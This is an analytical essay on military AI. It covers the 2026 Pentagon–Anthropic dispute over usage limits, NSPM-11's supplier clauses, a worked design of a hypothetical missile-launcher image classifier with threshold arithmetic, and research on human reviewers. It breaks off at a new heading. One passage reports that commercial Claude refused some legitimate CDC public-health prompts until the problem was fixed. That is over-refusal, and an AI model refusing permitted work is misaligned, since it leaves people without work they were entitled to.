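A company can refuse to sell its AI to a military, or write limits into the contract if the government agrees to them. But once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier usually cannot see what the military does with it or stop a use it objects to. Because governments forbid so little, a supplier's terms may be the only written ban on some uses. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fought openly over such terms.

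### What a supplier can enforce

An AI supplier can set a usage policy, which is a list of uses that the customer agrees to avoid. The policy might forbid an officer on a classified network from using a language model to choose targets for drones, but it works only if somebody notices a breach. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the policy on the Pentagon's version of Claude as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. If it learned of a breach, it could complain, sue or end the contract.

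A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals still work on a network the supplier cannot reach, but they are crude because the model has only its input to go on. A question about which of forty vehicles looks most like a rocket launcher could come from an analyst, a test engineer or a program steering a drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, so it can reject a model that refuses too much.

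Separate software can screen prompts and answers. On the commercial version of Claude, this software can sometimes intervene during a conversation. On the military version, it cannot block anything and only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

A supplier keeps more control over its model if the model runs only in the cloud, with the supplier's own safety software around it. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI requires this and will not put its models on "edge" devices such as drones, because it fears that doing so could lead to autonomous lethal weapons. A drone cannot reach a data centre when its radio link is jammed, so this restriction keeps the model from steering a weapon like the launcher hunter. But a model in the cloud could still draw up a target list for drones that fly on their own simpler software.

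Finally, a supplier can have its own security-cleared staff work alongside the military's. The supplier's staff may notice a worrying project that no filter would catch, but they see only what the military shows them, and secrecy rules restrict whom they can tell.

### From the contracts to the ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies were looser than for other customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

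That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

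Meanwhile the Pentagon was growing suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

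On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

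The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a caterer at an army base from using Claude to plan its menus. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that wider ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

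### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic went to court twice on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently.

The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems, and that the government had switched to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

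The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to block its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that is never updated. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception rather than a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

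The majority had a point about updates, since a military that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones from the supplier. But that is true of every AI company, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in having announced which uses it opposed. That makes sabotage less likely, because a saboteur would probably hide its objections. But the majority's reading doesn't require sabotage, because the Pentagon would still lose a function it wanted if Anthropic openly trained the next Claude to refuse work on autonomous weapons.

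The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

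A win may come too late to restore Claude's place in the Pentagon. By September, 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring, according to news reports in the California record.

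### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the orders against Anthropic. The agreement allows use "for all lawful purposes", according to SQ Magazine, but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It also rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract, because OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, runs its own safety software and involves security-cleared staff. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

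OpenAI is right that a limit backed by software is stronger than one written only in a contract. But its contract clause on autonomous weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The clause might therefore never apply to an autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's reviews. In that case, OpenAI's refusal to put its models on drones would do more than the clause to keep the models out of such weapons.

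In April, Google signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". An anonymous source in the company said both sides agreed that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. More than 600 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling the limits "aspirational language with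 no legal restrictions", which seems fair given the reported wording.

Much less is public about xAI's terms. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse.

### Why the government wants the last word

The government's first argument is that control over the military should be democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can try an officer who breaks the law of war, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This principle protects people on every side of politics, because a company that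 can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid aid to an ally, and its owners might be people whom Anthropic's supporters like much less.

The second, practical argument is that armed forces plan around the tools they have, and a commander cannot wait during an operation while a company decides whether a task counts as "autonomous warfare". The real-time phone call that Michael described would be unworkable in a missile attack, whatever Anthropic meant by it. If four suppliers each wrote their own exceptions, staff would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

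Both arguments give the Pentagon good reason to insist on its terms and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses them. They are weaker reasons for punishing the supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor. A written limit that both sides accept before the work begins gives the supplier little veto power, because the government has agreed to it and can plan around it.

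### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic's Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them. In his emails to Michael, he based the company's limits on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not on expertise in military operations. A maker knows things about its product that a buyer may not, and engine manufacturers normally state how hot their engines can safely run.

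But the Pentagon also evaluates models before using them, and it knows far more than Anthropic about how weapons fail in combat. The dispute was also about a possible future use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit cited the unpredictability of models like Claude as a reason for the government to worry about its supplier. Anthropic cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of weapons. If a model is too unpredictable to trust with a task its maker disapproves of, it is hard to see why it would be safe to let it choose targets when its maker approves.

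Anthropic objected to domestic surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, purchases and public posts for a million people but have only enough analysts to study a few hundred of them closely. A capable model could profile all of them, down to who attends which church or protest, and each step might be legal. But closing gaps in surveillance law is Congress's job, and a company's terms bind only its own customers.

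As AI models become more reliable, Anthropic's objection to using them in autonomous weapons weakens, because testing could eventually support that use, but its objection to using them for mass surveillance gets stronger, because more reliable models are better at profiling people. A contract could therefore tie the weapons limit to test results and the surveillance limit to a change in the law.

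### Does "lawful use" settle the disagreement?

For autonomous weapons, a "lawful use" standard already covers some of what Anthropic wanted, because the rules on precautions would probably forbid sending a weapon known to be unreliable over a village. The government can fairly say that the law already takes reliability into account, but that leaves open who judges reliability and on how much evidence. Under "any lawful use" terms, officials make that judgment, often in secret, and a supplier that disagrees has no contractual way to object.

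Anthropic objected that the law permits too much surveillance, so a promise of "lawful use" does not address its objection.

What the phrase permits can also change, because officials can rewrite many of the rules behind it, as the White House did in June 2026. A contract that only requires lawful use would allow more whenever those rules were loosened. If Congress passed stricter rules, they would apply without renegotiation, which is an advantage over relying on varying company policies.

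Congress may set limits itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. It would also require a way for people to supervise a system and intervene, records of how it selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. If it passed in that form, it would address Anthropic's concern about weapons more than its concern about surveillance.

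### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 makes the Pentagon's position policy for all the national security agencies. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause clearly covers a remote off-switch or a secret update, but it is less clear how it applies to ordinary safety measures. A filter the supplier runs in the cloud can block a request, so it may count as preventing use. A refusal trained into a model before delivery is different because the government can find it in testing and decide whether to accept it. Anthropic's usage policy gave the company no technical power to block anything, though an agency could argue that a right to end the contract has the same effect.

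A second clause requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor, which matters because military users often reach a model through another firm's product. Agencies may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year when national security requires it, and must report the exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

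The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, and says it is largely seen as a response to the Anthropic case. Agencies will probably read it that way, but the memorandum never mentions usage policies or requires "any lawful use" terms. A company that openly negotiates one limit and then keeps to its contract can reasonably argue that it has shown no such pattern.

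In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. The OpenAI and Google agreements predate the memorandum, so any change to them would come through amendments or renewals. Google's promise to adjust its filters on request fits the new policy well. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, which is harder to reconcile with a rule that companies must not be able to block use. If agencies apply the rule strictly, OpenAI would have to give up some of the control that it says makes its limits enforceable.

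The memorandum does not stop a company from turning work down. In February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But withdrawing limits only what the military can do with Google's models. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has made it a priority not to depend on a single supplier, so if one company declines a project, the Pentagon is likely to offer it to a competitor.

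## How are limits built into the design of an AI tool?

Engineers build a limit into an AI tool by making it specific, such as a rule about which pictures train the model, a number in the software, a button on the screen or a test that the tool must pass. The Pentagon has had ethical principles for AI since 2020 and a published method for applying them since 2023. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the principles cover all of the Pentagon's AI, including software that only finds or ranks possible targets.

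A hypothetical image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, shows how the method works. It examines every vehicle in drone video and flags those that may be missile launchers. It is not connected to any weapon. An analyst checks each alert and either dismisses it or passes it to the staff who choose targets.

### Five principles and six tenets

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019. The Pentagon adopted its own version in February 2020:

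- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it came about, and auditors can examine the methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each tool has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
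- Governable: the tool does what its makers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has a way for people to disengage or deactivate it.

"Equitable" applies to software that identifies launchers as well as to hiring software. If nearly all the civilian lorries in the training pictures come from one country, the classifier may mistake another country's water tankers for launchers and put their drivers at risk. "Reliable" is probably the most useful of the five to an engineer, because it ties testing to a stated use. Good results in sorting desert video for analysts don't show that a classifier is reliable in forests or for steering a weapon.

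In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo that added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They concern the organisation more than the tool. *Governance* means giving somebody the job and the authority to oversee AI projects. *Warfighter trust* means using testing and training to give troops good grounds to rely on a tool and to show them when not to. Under the *product and acquisition lifecycle* tenet, teams manage risks from the start of a project to its end. *Requirements validation* means writing responsible use into the specification. A *responsible AI ecosystem* involves cooperation with allies, companies and universities, and an *AI workforce* is one with the right education. How closely projects follow the tenets depends a good deal on who has to check that they do.

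The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 broke the tenets into tasks for particular offices. One product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published in November 2023. The Toolkit is a voluntary set of questions, risk guides and links to software that a project team works through as it develops its tool. The team first writes "statements of concern" about what could go wrong. It then turns each concern into something measurable, improves the tool, evaluates the result, logs its decisions and keeps monitoring after release.

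Congress has since given the principles some legal backing. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, documentation and compliance with ethical principles (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The law sets no performance thresholds, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A launcher classifier used by forty analysts would not qualify, though its mistakes could matter far more than those of an office chatbot with 50,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most consequential systems may have few users, and that the law leaves their assessment unclear.

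The method also takes time, which the Pentagon's leaders are reluctant to spend. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

### From a first idea to a trained model

At intake, the team records that the classifier will flag possible launchers in daytime drone video of open country, so that an analyst can check them. It also lists excluded uses, such as analysing night video or video of towns, or guiding a munition. Someone takes ownership of the project and finds out which laws and policies apply. The first statements of concern might be that the classifier will flag long civilian lorries, that the enemy will disguise launchers as lorries, and that analysts will stop looking at vehicles without a flag. Dropping the idea at intake also wastes the least work, for instance if a radar already finds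 the launchers.

Next, the team turns the concerns into requirements that can be tested, such as "An analyst can open the original video from any alert in one step." A requirement like "The tool shall support human judgment" is useless because no test could show that the tool had failed it. A minimum detection rate is testable, but it needs a limit on false alarms, since a program could otherwise detect every launcher by flagging every vehicle.

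Many later mistakes begin with the data. Pictures of launchers often come from parades and exercises, where the vehicles are clean and in the open. The team also needs pictures of muddy and half-hidden launchers, decoys, and plenty of cranes, tankers and buses. It should divide the pictures between training and testing by vehicle and place, not by frame. Ten minutes of video of one launcher yields thousands of nearly identical frames, and if some are used for training and others for testing, a good result may only mean that the classifier has memorised that launcher. For each picture, the team records the source, who labelled it, and whether a second expert disagreed.

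An enemy may also try to corrupt the data, for example by planting pictures with false labels. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2026 law requires a separate security framework to address such "data poisoning", along with insider threats and tampering.

Engineers decide what the classifier can do during development. They can give it a third answer, "cannot tell", for images unlike any in its training data. They can make it shut down after dark, because nobody has tested it on night video. They can also leave out any data link to a weapon, though a hurried officer can still copy the coordinates from an alert into another system by hand.

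### What 95% detection means

Suppose that in testing the classifier detects 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. The unit then uses it over an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. At those rates, it correctly flags 95 launchers but also flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles, so only 95 of its 293 alerts, or 32%, are right.

The classifier gives each vehicle a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the classifier might detect 80% of launchers and raise false alarms on 0.1% of other vehicles.

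| Among 10,000 vehicles with 100 launchers | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 198 | about 10 |
| Total alerts | 293 | about 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 32% | 89% |

The looser setting produces so many wrong alerts because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them adds up. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, the share of alerts that are right is

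*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For the looser threshold, that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 0.32.

The result depends heavily on *p*, a property of the battlefield and not of the software. If the enemy withdraws most of its launchers and leaves ten, the share of correct alerts falls from 32% to under 5% at the looser threshold and from 89% to about 44% at the stricter one, even though the classifier is unchanged. A promise that "a third of alerts will be right" therefore means little without the number of launchers the unit expects to find.

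Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. At the looser threshold, the classifier labels about 98% of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label about 99% correctly.

Testers also need enough different vehicles to support their figures. If the classifier detects 95 of 100 test launchers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Low false alarm rates are harder to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to run the classifier on roughly 3,000 different non-launchers without a single false alarm. Using 3,000 frames of the same five lorries would not be enough. These figures also apply only if the battlefield resembles the test, which the enemy will try to prevent with nets, paint and decoys.

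### Who should choose the threshold?

No threshold removes both kinds of error. The looser setting finds 15 more launchers than the stricter one but adds about 188 false alerts, or 12 to 13 for each extra launcher. If an analyst needs two minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes almost ten hours at the looser setting and three at the stricter one.

The commander who answers for the operation should decide whether the extra launchers are worth seven hours. Engineers can show what each setting would do, but choosing one means weighing the risk of failing to prevent a rocket attack against exhausted analysts and the risk of striking a tanker. Testers can say how reliable the figures are, analysts can say how many alerts they can properly check, and a legal officer can say what would have to happen between an alert and a strike.

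There is a case for letting units adjust the threshold, because they know their own terrain and staffing. A sensible arrangement is for the commander to approve a range that testers have examined and let the unit move within it. The supplier should not change the threshold, even by accident. A new version of the model may give the same lorry a different score, which would change the effect of a 0.7 threshold, so the team has to set it again after every update.

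The right setting also depends on what happens after the alert. The looser setting is reasonable for a first search through hours of video, where analysts check every alert. The munition that hunts launchers has no radio link, so no analyst can check its targets. If it used this classifier at the stricter setting, about one attack in nine would hit something other than a launcher, and in the area with only ten launchers, more than half would. Approval for one use should therefore not carry over to another, even if the software is identical.

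A unit can also use both thresholds to sort its alerts. The roughly 90 alerts above the stricter threshold go into a first queue, where 89% are right. The other 203 go into a second queue, which contains 15 launchers. Analysts quickly find most of the launchers the tool flagged, but on a busy day they may never open the second queue. The unit is then using only the stricter threshold, even if its official procedure includes both.

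The project's log should record the threshold, the version of the model, the intended use and area, the measured error rates, the expected number of launchers, who chose the threshold and why, and when the choice is due for review. An entry might read, "We chose the looser setting because we can spare ten hours of review but cannot accept twenty missed launchers." If the unit later loses half its analysts, a new commander can see that the assumption about review time no longer holds. If a strike goes wrong, investigators can find out who accepted which risk, and on what evidence.

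### What the analyst sees

An interface can make it easier or nearly impossible for a person to check an AI tool's output seriously. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted analyst may lack), and the motivation to do the job well. Interface design can help most with the first two, though it also affects the others.

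The screen should show the classifier's uncertainty in a form the analyst can use. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that about 94% of the vehicles scoring 0.94 in a test really are launchers. Without calibration, a score of 0.94 may not mean a 94% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Even a calibrated score is accurate only where launchers are about as common as they were in the test. The analyst would learn more from a statement such as "In tests over similar country, three in ten alerts like this one were launchers." A warning that the picture is unlike the training data would also help.

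The analyst also needs the source imagery. A small cropped picture with a red box around the vehicle can leave out the school next door and the minute of video in which the crew unloads furniture. The alert should open the original recording at the relevant moment and show the time, place and sensor. Independent evidence, such as a patrol's report, should be just as easy to reach.

Before passing on an alert, the analyst should have to give a reason, such as "launch rails visible behind the cab". A menu with "confirmed" already selected is inadequate because the analyst can accept it without giving a reason. The software should also ask for a short reason when the analyst dismisses an alert. Otherwise, dismissing alerts becomes the quick way to clear the queue, and the unit misses launchers that the classifier had found.

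Finally, the stop control has to work beyond the analyst's screen. If an analyst withdraws an alert after the targeting staff have copied its coordinates, the withdrawal has to reach those staff. Testers should try this during an exercise and measure how long it takes. There should also be a way to shut down the whole classifier and a plan for searching without it, because people will hesitate to switch off a tool they cannot replace.

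Users may also want a clear role, insight into how the system reaches its results, work that makes a real contribution, and contact with other reviewers. Participants wanted these things in four design workshops held by Faas and colleagues, where psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

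These were small workshops about a civilian task, and they show what reviewers wanted, not which screen helped them catch the most mistakes. Still, an analyst with 293 alerts faces a similar problem. Sending more of the borderline cases to experienced analysts would probably make the work more interesting, but checking only those cases would be dangerous because a good decoy may get a very high score.

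### From fielding to retirement

Fielding should start small, for example with one unit running the classifier for a month alongside its usual manual search and comparing the results before relying on it. Somebody also has to confirm that the unit's drones carry the same camera as the ones used in the tests, and that the analysts have learned where the classifier does badly. The commander then signs an approval for a particular version, use and area.

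Once the classifier is in use, false alarms are easy to count because analysts dismiss them, but missed launchers are much harder to count because nothing appears on the screen. At the looser threshold, the 9,707 vehicles without a flag include five launchers. If analysts check 500 of those vehicles at random, they have less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of the five. Because random checks are not enough, the unit can also insert recordings of known launchers into the video to see if the classifier flags them, compare its alerts with other intelligence, and review old video after every rocket attack.

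The team should decide in advance when to pause the classifier. It is reasonable to investigate if the share of correct alerts falls, but a fall does not prove there is a fault. The classifier may have got worse because of snow or a new camera, or there may be fewer launchers. The recordings of known launchers help distinguish these cases, since the detection rate on them should stay the same if only the number of launchers has changed.

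To retire a classifier, the team has to take every copy out of use, warn anyone whose own software relies on its alerts, and archive the old version and its logs so that investigators can rerun a disputed case. It should also look for old alerts in other databases, where one may remain for years as a "suspected launcher site" after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

### The Senate's draft

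Much of this good practice is optional, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would make some of it law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the directive's flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a list of requirements for systems.

| The draft would require | What testers can check | What somebody still has to judge |
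|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Whether the screen shows what the system is doing in time to react | Whether one person can follow that many systems or alerts |
| A way to intervene or terminate | Whether the control works, how fast, and under jamming | When to use it |
| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Whether people can take over when testers cut the data or break a sensor | Which failures are worth preparing for |
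| Monitoring data for the controllers | Whether the data arrive complete and on time | Which information they need |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Whether an investigator can reconstruct a past selection | Whether the selection was a good one |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether units file reports, and how soon | What counts as a near miss |

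The records and the repository may be the most valuable items, because they would remain after the operators had moved to other posts. Both need to be defined more clearly. An image classifier contains millions of numbers and no list of reasons, so a record of its "logic" might mean the picture, the model version, the score and the threshold, which would at least let an investigator run the case again. Counting every false alarm as a near miss would produce 198 reports for each 10,000 vehicles, and nobody would read them. Counting only strikes that somebody called off at the last moment would leave out the bus that scored 0.97 and that an analyst happened to recognise.

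The draft would also set testing criteria and require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office could hardly do this extra work well with a third of its budget.

The draft is less clear about weapons that nobody can reach after launch. Read literally, a requirement for supervision and a means of intervention would rule out the launcher hunter. But the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Perhaps setting the search area and time limit before launch would count as supervision, and an automatic abort as intervention. If so, the list is much less demanding than it looks. Congress should define supervision and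 intervention in the text, because otherwise the Pentagon will decide what they mean.

The draft would flatly prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do. Other limits are less firm. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the strength of that ban depends on what "appropriate" means.

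The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the text also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, that aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force.

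The House's approach would suit the launcher classifier better than the Senate's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House markup would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software for developing targets. That clearly covers decision support, the largest gap in Directive 3000.09. But the Pentagon would decide the content of the guidelines, whereas the Senate's list would put at least some of it in statute. The best result would combine the House's scope with the Senate's list.

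None of this is law yet. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 14 July a vote to move towards debating the bill failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. On 8 December both chambers released new versions, which still had differences to resolve (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

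The U.S. House of Representatives' December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a "test and evaluation repository", which is easy to confuse with the Senate's incident repository. The House Armed Services Committee described its earlier version as a central repository of facilities and other assets for testing weapons. That might help testers find a suitable range, but it would not help them learn how earlier systems had failed.

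### How much can a test settle?

A test can determine whether a control works, how often a classifier is wrong on a given set of pictures, and whether a log is complete. However good the engineering is, people still have to judge how many wrong alerts are too many, whether an attack would be proportionate, and whether a commander understood the risk. A law or contract can require someone to make each judgment by a certain date, sign it and give reasons. The judgment may still be wrong, but a reviewer can then challenge a specific decision and the reasons given for it.

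Teams may work hard on whatever testers measure and neglect the rest. Suppose the launcher classifier has everything on the Senate's list. Its stop control works, its logs are complete and its operators receive all the data they need. The unit then assigns one analyst to the looser threshold's 293 alerts and wants them cleared within an hour. The analyst would have about 12 seconds for each alert, but the classifier would still pass the test for every item on the list.

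## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes and miss others, and they sometimes overrule the system when it is right. Few studies have measured how often each happens among military staff. The best evidence comes from two experiments in which people identified aircraft with advice from an AI system, and from investigations into air defence crews who wrongly shot down planes.

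### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, such as an alert that marks a crane lorry as a missile launcher, which psychologists call an error of commission. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an analyst skips past a launcher that the software missed.

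Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than the alternative. An analyst who has seen the software mistake three buses for launchers may dismiss the fourth alert, even though it correctly identifies a launcher.

A reviewer who tries to dismiss more false alerts can also end up dismissing more true ones. At its stricter threshold, the launcher classifier is right in about 80 of its 90 alerts. Suppose a sceptical analyst dismisses eight of the ten false alerts but also eight of the 80 true ones. Two harmless vehicles are then passed on as launchers and eight launchers are dismissed, which makes ten mistakes among the alerts, the same number as without the analyst. The review has not made the unit more accurate, but it is still worth having if striking a water tanker is much worse than missing a launcher.

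In general, suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong, and a reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *r* of the right ones. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*.

If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 2% of its correct outputs adds more mistakes than they remove, even if they catch every error. Whether review helps therefore depends on the reviewer's tendency to accept wrong outputs, their tendency to reject correct ones, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

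### Nine countries and a drawing of an aeroplane

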